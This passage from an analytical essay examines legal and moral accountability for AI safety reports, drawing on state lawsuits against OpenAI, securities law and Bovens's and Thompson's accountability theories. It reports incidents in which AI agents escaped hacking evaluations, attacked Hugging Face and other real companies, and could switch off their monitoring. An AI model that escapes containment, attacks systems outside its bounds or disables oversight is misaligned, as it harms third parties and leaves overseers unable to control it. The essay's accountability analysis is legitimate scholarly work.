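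They went further and asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. An escape like this one is an obvious reason to pause. But these tests produce much of the evidence about cyber risk in a system card, so a long halt might leave OpenAI knowing less about models that other companies or criminals would soon match.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI on 1 June over ChatGPT's effects on users, particularly children. According to PPC Land (2026), his complaint is over 80 pages long, contains ten counts, names five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

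Three of the counts in Florida's case against OpenAI allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under the state's consumer law. Another alleges fraudulent misrepresentation over OpenAI's safety claims, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. The fraud count is harder to prove because Florida will normally have to show that OpenAI knew a statement was false and that people relied on it.

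Florida has named Altman, which makes it harder to place responsibility on the company alone. In consumer cases, courts generally ask whether an executive took part in the deception, or knew about it and had the power to stop it. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final decision on releases, which could help Florida show that he had that power, but it would not show what he knew. California has not named any individual, but could add one using the "Doe" placeholders.

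The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time California filed its case. Those suits are about harm to users, so they are unlikely to reveal much about how OpenAI tests for catastrophic risks.

The FTC has opened an investigation of the whole industry, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow said the investigation came after the Hugging Face attack and could take years. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack may not have prompted it.

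The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates the order. An industry-wide inquiry would at least address OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

### When investors are the audience

Investors can also sue under securities law. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator. If the document contains a material false statement or a misleading omission, buyers can usually recover their losses from the company without proving that it knew about the problem, and often even if they never read the document.

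Directors and the executives who sign the registration statement are liable too, unless they can show they made a reasonable investigation. A system card is normally unsigned. If a developer repeated a claim from its system card in a registration statement, those directors and executives would have a personal reason to ask who had checked it.

Once the shares are trading, investors can sue over misleading statements made elsewhere, including in a safety report. They must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss. They may not have to show that they read the report, because courts can presume that the market price reflected it. Alphabet and Meta already face this risk because their shares trade publicly. The same anti-fraud rule applies to private share sales, but each investor would usually have to prove that they relied on the misleading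 statement.

Shareholders may care a lot about a safety claim that hardly matters to ChatGPT subscribers, because a containment failure can lead to lawsuits, halted training and a cancelled launch, which all affect the company's value.

Investors can also sue when a company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018, after finding a bug that had exposed Google+ users' data, Alphabet told shareholders that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. An AI developer would risk a similar claim if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape when they had already done so dozens of times.

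Companies get more protection from liability for forward-looking statements if they add specific warnings, but this protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering. Securities law also compensates only investors, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the attack. Even shareholders would have little to claim if the developer's share price did not fall.

### Whether lawsuits will make reports vaguer

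Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The company reported that agents could switch off their monitoring, published research on the limits of supervision and told the state about the 80 losses of control. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been legally safer if it had published less.

Nike's behaviour after the 2002 ruling supports this worry. It withheld its next corporate responsibility report, citing the legal risk. But the lawsuit reduced disclosure for only a few years. The case settled in 2003, and in 2005 Nike resumed reporting with a fuller document that listed its suppliers' factories. Nike had been able to stop reporting because it had no legal duty to publish the report.

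Frontier developers have less freedom to publish nothing. SB 53 requires transparency reports from them, and the EU requires much more from companies that sell there. Once a company has given an assurance, leaving out a fact that contradicts it can be deceptive. A developer that published nothing would still face the nuisance claim.

California alleges that OpenAI's earlier assurances were deceptive, and the company's later admissions are evidence of that. A careful lawyer could therefore tell a client to keep publishing its failures but stop promising "constant" oversight unless it can prove that claim. Readers would lose very little if companies followed that advice.

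Kierans and colleagues argue that detailed safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers reported that good documentation of governance can lower legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. One of the four writers worked at Hugging Face, though the paper predates the attack. The comparison with nuclear power is only partly convincing, because American nuclear operators have a legal cap on their liability for accidents and a specialist regulator, and AI developers have neither. Records also help only a company that acted reasonably, and they could cause one whose staff ignored a warning to lose in court.

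The objection is strongest for material that no law requires, such as a candid technical report on an accident or a study of why monitoring fails. A developer could stop publishing these and still meet its legal duties with a short summary. Other companies would then lose the kind of warning that led Anthropic to search its own test runs in July.

Under California's evidence law, a plaintiff generally cannot use a company's repair of a problem to prove that its earlier conduct was negligent. Courts often don't extend that protection to a report that analyses what went wrong. Lawmakers could extend it to prompt accident reports, but they would have to exclude earlier false assurances, or a developer could excuse years of deception by confessing after it was caught. Attorneys general can act without new legislation. Courts must already consider wilfulness and persistence when they set penalties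 under California's Unfair Competition Law, so Attorney General Rob Bonta could announce that he will seek lower penalties from developers that correct a false statement before his office finds it.

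## How well accountability frameworks classify reports with many contributors

The placeholders for unnamed defendants in California's lawsuit may be useful because outsiders still do not know who at OpenAI decided to carry on after the warnings. Ordinary safety reports pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Test staff, executives, outside evaluators and contractors all contribute to a system card, so each can blame someone else when a sentence in it is wrong.

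In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is to hold any official morally responsible for a government policy when so many officials shape it. Later writers have applied the idea to companies, software and AI. Their theories can differ on who should account for the same report.

### Sorting accounts by four questions

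For Bovens, whether accountability exists at all is a yes-or-no matter. He sorts the relationships that meet his definition by asking four questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who is the forum? | Political (legislators, voters); legal (courts); administrative (auditors, inspectors); professional (peers, disciplinary bodies); social (interest groups, clients, the public) |
| Who is the actor? | Corporate (the organisation); hierarchical (the person at the top); collective (any member, for the whole); individual (each person, for their own part) |
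| What is the account about? | Financial (money); procedural (how the actor did something); product (what came out of it) |
| Why does the actor owe it? | Vertical (the forum has formal power over the actor); diagonal (the forum reports to somebody who has such power); horizontal (the actor answers voluntarily, or to an equal) |

Bovens gives the example of the president of the European Commission, who answers to the European Parliament. The relationship is political because Parliament is a political body, and hierarchical because the president answers for the whole Commission. It is financial or procedural if the dispute is about how the Commission managed money. It is vertical because a two-thirds vote in Parliament can force the Commission to resign.

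An organisation often answers to several forums at once, each with its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. It mirrors the problem of many hands, in which one forum faces many possible actors.

A forum that holds the organisation itself to account need not find out which employee did what. Under hierarchical accountability, the person at the top takes the blame in public and then questions the staff below. Collective accountability is cruder because it lets a forum hold any member to account for everything. Bovens thinks this is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. In the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, it would have treated a statistician who only processed data the same as the director who ordered secret accounts. Bovens considers individual accountability, which medical tribunals use, the most morally adequate approach.

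Under a corporate approach, OpenAI is accountable for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating. Under a hierarchical approach, its chief executive is. An individual approach, the fairest of the three, would require knowing who designed the tests and what each member of the Safety Advisory Group advised. OpenAI does not publish this information, so outsiders cannot use the individual approach unless a court or regulator gets the records for them.

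Bovens designed these categories for public bodies, and some of them fit companies badly. A company's board is not an elected assembly, a court or an outside inspector, although Bovens says his list of forums is incomplete. A paying client is harder to classify. Bovens mentions contracts as a source of obligation, but a reader could fairly call a contractual relationship horizontal, because the parties are formally equal, or vertical, because the client can demand work and withhold payment.

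### Personal responsibility inside an organisation

Thompson argues that blaming the person at the top, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He would hold an official responsible only if that official helped cause the outcome, by acting or failing to act, and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) explains how to apply these two criteria in large organisations and which excuses to reject.

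Accepting "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" as an excuse for one person would also excuse every possible replacement, leaving nobody responsible. People commonly offer this excuse, and it is often true in a company, where somebody else can usually do the same job. Suppose a test needs approval from only one of two reviewers, and both carelessly approve it. Neither approval was necessary, but Thompson would count both as causes, because each would have been necessary if the other reviewer had refused.

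He also recommends describing the outcome as narrowly as possible. Finding one person who caused the Hugging Face attack would be hard, but it should be much easier to find the people who advised on 27 June that the suspicious evaluation did not need to stop, or those who restarted cybersecurity evaluations after the server crash.

Under Thompson's approach, ignorance is a weak excuse for an executive, who can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely. An OpenAI executive's responsibility would depend on whether they should have expected that agents might escape from a hacking test, even if nobody had predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face.

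Officials also say they had no choice. Thompson replies that limited options reduce what a person can be blamed for but do not remove all responsibility. Irregular has cited the AI labs' tight deadlines. These may explain why it could not read every log, but it probably had time to check the internet connection before starting.

Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit, because the harm from a large failure can greatly exceed what individuals can fairly be blamed for, even added together. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further, describing a "problem of no hands" in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that such conclusions are hasty and result mainly from the method used to reach them. This dispute matters less for safety reports than it might seem, because nobody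 has yet seen enough of OpenAI's internal records to know whether any responsibility would remain after individuals were assigned their share.

Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. These overseers would look for structural faults and either fix them or recommend changes. If they neglected that job and another failure followed, outsiders would know whom to blame, however many people contributed to the failure. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but the people who know it best often depend on friends inside it. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would have the same difficulty.

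Thompson illustrates the drawback of avoiding names with the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its ten members interviewed hundreds of people and produced a 567-page report, but deliberately blamed no individual. One of the commission's leaders later said a list of "bad actors" would have destroyed the commission and its credibility. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks an analysis that doesn't assign individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

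Anthropic made a similar choice when it reviewed its July incidents without assigning blame. Engineers have good reason to hold blameless reviews, because staff who fear punishment may hide mistakes. Thompson's objection is a reason to limit such reviews to the first stage. A company could collect the facts without threatening anyone, then decide who must prevent the next incident. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers do some of this.

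### How computing makes blame harder to place

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, described four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated them for machine learning.

Machine learning adds more contributors because different people frame the task, collect the data, train the model, evaluate it and monitor it in use. They also build on other organisations' models and tools, made by many more contributors. Even Astra's score for refusing hacking requests depended partly on the people who built and instructed the AI models that wrote the test prompts.

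Nissenbaum complained that programmers treated "bugs" as natural hazards for which nobody was to blame. In 2026, developers used the word "misconfiguration" in much the same way to explain how models had reached real companies from Irregular's environments. Calling a fault a misconfiguration leaves out who made it. Cooper and colleagues point out that an "inevitable" bug can become negligence as tools and professional norms improve. Now that Anthropic has told its testers to check each environment, an open connection at one of those testers would be harder to excuse.

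Blaming the computer is the barrier to accountability most specific to AI agents. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. The comparison may not suit an agent that reasons about its target, but such an agent still cannot pay compensation or resign. METR and Redwood concentrated on the behaviour of OpenAI's models. They were not excusing OpenAI, but a reader could learn far more from their report about the agents than about the people who let them run.

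Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version. Engineers who promise that a system will detect tumours with 94% accuracy, and deliver it, may treat each missed tumour as an expected error rather than something they must answer for. The same could happen with the 2.4% of exploit requests that the ordinary version of Astra completed. If a criminal used one of those exploits, OpenAI could say that the model had performed as described, but the people there who decided that this rate was low enough for release could still have to justify their decision.

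One barrier to accountability, ownership without liability, arises when a company benefits from a system but disclaims responsibility for the harm it causes, or cites trade secrets to deny auditors access. OpenAI's power to remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report is a milder form of the same problem.

Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's moral account with Bovens's. People who cause harm through their own fault should almost always have to answer for it, and anyone harmed should almost always be able to demand an explanation. An organisation can also be accountable without being at fault, because it has the money to compensate victims or is best able to explain what happened. Anthropic could therefore owe an explanation to the companies its models attacked even if Irregular alone had left the connection open.

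### Suppliers and named owners

In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined accountability in AI supply chains, where separate organisations develop, deploy and operate the parts of one system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which builds on their work, says researchers have documented relatively few of the actual relationships between these organisations. Safety reports illustrate this, since readers learned from a series of accidents how many developers used Irregular.

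Risks can go undetected or undisclosed when a system has several suppliers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). One supplier may keep a known risk confidential or not realise that it has created one. Sometimes the risk arises only when two suppliers' work is combined. That seems to have happened in Anthropic's tests, where models had an internet connection but their prompt said they did not. The connection would have been less dangerous if the models had known that they might reach real systems, and the prompt would have been accurate in a sealed environment. The combination led models to attack real companies while being told that this was impossible.

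The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. For the same tests, this gives a mixed result:

| Criterion | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Supplied the model and the prompt | Supplied and operated the environment |
| Knowledge | Had the records of its own runs | Was better placed to know how the network was set up |
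| Control | Could stop its evaluations, and did | Could close the connection |
| Ability to prevent harm | Could have checked the logs and transcripts | Could have tested the environment before each run |

Neither company could have been an innocent bystander. But the criteria include no rule for weighing one against another, so two people could agree on every cell and still divide the responsibility differently.

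Companies can use a responsibility-assignment matrix to divide work in advance. It lists tasks down the side and people or teams across the top. In the common RACI version, the letters in the cells stand for "responsible" (does the work), "accountable" (makes sure it gets done), "consulted" and "informed". Each task should have exactly one accountable person.

OpenAI's framework almost fills in a row of such a matrix for Astra's rating. The test staff are responsible, the chief executive or a designee is accountable, the Safety Advisory Group is consulted and the board's safety committee is informed. For the tests at Irregular, the most important row would have been "confirm that the environment is sealed". Filling in that row together might have exposed the misunderstanding that Anthropic blamed.

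"Accountable" has a narrower meaning in the matrix than in Bovens's work. The matrix identifies someone inside the arrangement but gives no outsider the right to question that person, and a company can keep the matrix private. The EU Code of Practice's division of responsibility is also internal.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a more informative standard summary of a model's evaluations. (Evaluation Cards, from 2026, is a separate proposal.) They reviewed 68 papers about how developers report evaluations and identified three groups of problems: outsiders cannot reproduce the results, cannot find or understand them, and cannot hold anyone to account for them.

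Dhar and colleagues want a report to name any outside evaluator and link to its assessment of the exact version tested. They also want it to identify the team that must respond when somebody challenges a claim, with published deadlines for a decision. This would not give each claim an owner, but readers would know where to send questions, such as one about the exceptions to Astra's monitoring.

Dhar and colleagues tried to complete their summary for three models, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemini Flash 2.0, but could not fill in an outside evaluator's risk assessment for any of them. Google's announcement of the Gemini model mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave none of its findings. The summary also needs work, because the sample version has a space for the outside evaluator's name but none for the team that answers challenges. The researchers acknowledge that they have not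 yet tested whether the format helps readers.

It would be reasonable to name an owner for a few important claims in a long system card, such as a threshold judgement, a statement that safeguards are sufficient or a result from an outside tester, but not for every sentence. The owner could be an office instead of a person. This would protect staff from harassment, and a regulator would still know which office to contact first.

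### Four cases in one table

Bovens's scheme classifies accountability relationships, and a single report can belong to several. The table below classifies each report by the relationship in which the forum has the clearest claim to an answer.

| | Astra's Critical rating | Tests in Irregular's environments | METR and Redwood's report | OpenAI's missing risk tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI (corporate) | Irregular (corporate) | The three investigators (individual) | OpenAI OpCo LLC (corporate) |
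| Forum | The board's safety committee (no exact category) | The developers that hired it (social, as clients) | Readers and fellow researchers (social) | California's attorney general, through a court (legal) |
| Conduct | How OpenAI reached the rating (procedural) | Failing to seal the environments (procedural) | The accuracy of the findings (product) | Leaving tiers out of system cards (procedural) |
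| Obligation | The committee's formal powers (vertical) | A contract (vertical or horizontal) | Self-imposed (horizontal) | SB 53 (vertical) |
| Possible consequence | A halted release | Lost business | Lost credibility | Up to $1 million per violation |

Careful readers could fill in several of these cells differently. For Astra's rating, someone who works on California law would probably replace the board committee with the attorney general, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessment. A European lawyer would choose the EU AI Office, because OpenAI owes it an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. All three accountability relationships are real, but they involve different standards. The committee can ask whether the release is wise, while the attorney general has to ask whether OpenAI followed its framework and told the truth.

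The disagreement about forums mostly goes away if each reader makes a separate column for every forum, but the disagreement about conduct remains. If the account is about procedure, OpenAI can answer by showing that the right people reviewed the right evidence. If it is about the product, OpenAI also has to defend the rating. The definition of Critical depends on words such as "hardened", so reviewers could follow the procedure perfectly and still reach the wrong rating.

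The Irregular case is hard to classify because the affected companies had the best reason to demand an explanation but no contract with Irregular. Irregular owed its clients an account of the open connection. It says it made sure the affected companies knew, but informing them is not the same as answering to them. Those companies could perhaps sue, so the case involves legal accountability if that possibility counts. If only existing duties to explain count, there is what Bovens calls an accountability deficit.

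A reader could also treat Anthropic as the actor and the public as the forum. The answers in almost every row would then change, because Anthropic published its account voluntarily and risked its reputation rather than a contract. When a contractor answers only to its clients, the public has to rely on those clients for an account of what happened.

In the third case, METR and Redwood's investigators can be classified as an actor, because they answer to readers for the accuracy of their findings, or as a forum, because they questioned OpenAI's staff and passed judgement on how its models behaved. If they were a forum, their relationship with OpenAI could be diagonal, like that of an audit office whose findings go to parliament, because OpenAI's board committee was overseeing the company's investigation and could act on what they found. It could equally be horizontal, because OpenAI invited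 them voluntarily and the published terms did not require the committee to respond.

The investigators do not fit professional accountability well, even though fellow researchers are their most competent judges. Bovens uses the term for accountability to associations that set binding standards and can discipline their members. AI evaluators have no licence that they could lose for writing a misleading report, as a doctor could. California's register of auditors could change this if it covers work like METR's.

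The missing tiers are the easiest case in one respect. People disagree about whether OpenAI had to publish them, but not about whether the attorney general can demand an explanation. An actor can be accountable for something it did correctly, so both sides of the legal dispute could accept the same classification.

The Midas Project, which made the allegation, is harder to classify. It could not compel an answer, but it publicised the issue and OpenAI gave a short reply. Bovens accepts bad publicity and an informal obligation as sufficient, but the actor must feel obliged to explain itself, and it is unclear whether OpenAI felt obliged. The exchange could be classified as either weak social accountability or public relations.

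A completed table does not measure how well an arrangement works. Bovens assesses that separately, using three possible standards: whether elected representatives gain control, whether the arrangement prevents abuse of power, and whether organisations learn. Anthropic's search of its own records after OpenAI's disclosure met the learning standard, although no forum had required the search. It did little to restrain either company's power, because both had decided for themselves what to disclose.

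### How consistently people would classify the cases

The table is a single worked example, so it is not evidence that different people would fill in the cells the same way. To test this, researchers would need to give several people the same documents and instructions, have them work separately, and compare the results.

The closest figure from the indexes of AI companies is the 89.4% agreement between the two researchers who scored the Foundation Model Transparency Index. This is encouraging, but deciding whether a company has disclosed a particular fact is easier than classifying a report with many contributors.

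Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Companies averaged about 31 points out of 100 before they responded to their provisional scores. If both researchers had awarded points at that rate but at random, they would have agreed about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes chance agreement:

(0.894 − 0.572) ÷ (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The result of 0.75 is approximate because scores varied widely between companies, but it is respectable for work that involves judgement.

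Bovens's scheme gives readers more opportunities to disagree. It has five kinds of forum, four kinds of actor, three kinds of conduct and three kinds of obligation, which makes 180 combinations. Suppose two people agreed on each label 89.4% of the time, independently of the other labels. They would agree on all four in about 64% of cases (0.894⁴). In practice, somebody who chose a different forum would probably choose a different obligation too, so the true figure could differ.

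Dhar and colleagues sorted papers for their review using a more common and less informative procedure, in which one researcher assigned the categories, two others checked them, and the group discussed any disagreements. This can catch mistakes, but the checkers saw the first researcher's answers, so it does not measure how often the researchers would have agreed independently. Dhar and colleagues do not report an agreement figure in the body of the paper.

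Two rules would probably make the classification of safety reports more consistent. The first is to give each combination of actor and forum its own entry, so that classifiers don't have to choose between the attorney general and the EU AI Office. The second is to give contracts their own category, because they determine much of what outside evaluators and contractors are obliged to do. Neither rule would settle what a company meant by an ambiguous promise.

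### Whether the developer should answer for everything it publishes

A simple solution is to hold the developer fully accountable for its reports, whoever contributed to them. The developer chooses its contractors, controls their access to the model and edits the final document. Readers would know whom to question, and the developer would have a stronger reason to check its contractors' work because it could not blame them. This would also protect junior staff from blame for an executive's decision.

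Cooper and colleagues support a related rule for harm, strict liability, under which a company must compensate victims even if nobody proves it was at fault. They would apply it to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. They argue that victims now often bear the cost when so many people contributed to the harm that nobody can establish who is to blame. Under such a rule, the companies that models attacked from Irregular's environments could be compensated without first having to sort out a misunderstanding between two other companies.

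The opposing view is that holding one organisation responsible for everything gives the others too little reason to be careful. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to make one member of a supply chain wholly responsible. Thompson similarly argues that individuals may behave less responsibly if only their organisation is ever held responsible. A developer could punish a careless contractor by ending its contract, but it might do so quietly, and other developers could then hire the same company.

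Irregular's case makes this objection hard to dismiss. Each developer more or less answered for its own incident, but several of them used Irregular as a contractor. Each could see only its own tests, so only Irregular could see the pattern across them. Holding only developers accountable would leave no one accountable for that pattern.

Holding the developer fully accountable would also be wrong for independent reports. If OpenAI had to answer for METR and Redwood's findings, it could reasonably demand control over what they wrote. The investigators should answer for their findings, and OpenAI for the access it gave, the passages it removed and how it describes the findings in its own documents.

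Both views are more persuasive without the assumption that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, contrary to the common worry that it leaves a gap in which nobody is morally responsible for harm. The four cases look more like abundance, since each has several plausible candidates for responsibility. Holding Irregular to account for its network need not excuse Anthropic for failing to check it.

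The developer should answer to the public and to regulators for everything in its own reports, including its decision to rely on other people's results. Contributors should also answer for the parts they controlled, and to someone other than the developer that pays them or gives them access. But Bovens warns that organisations can face too many overlapping demands to account for themselves. A small evaluator might give up the work if every minor error led to an inquiry. Limiting contributors' duty to serious failures, such as a test that reaches systems outside its boundaries, would keep the burden manageable.

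For those failures, the contractor could report directly to the state office that already receives developers' incident reports. Irregular would then have had to tell officials about each affected customer, whether or not that customer was ready to announce the incident. The office could have connected the incidents without waiting for four developers to disclose them one at a time.
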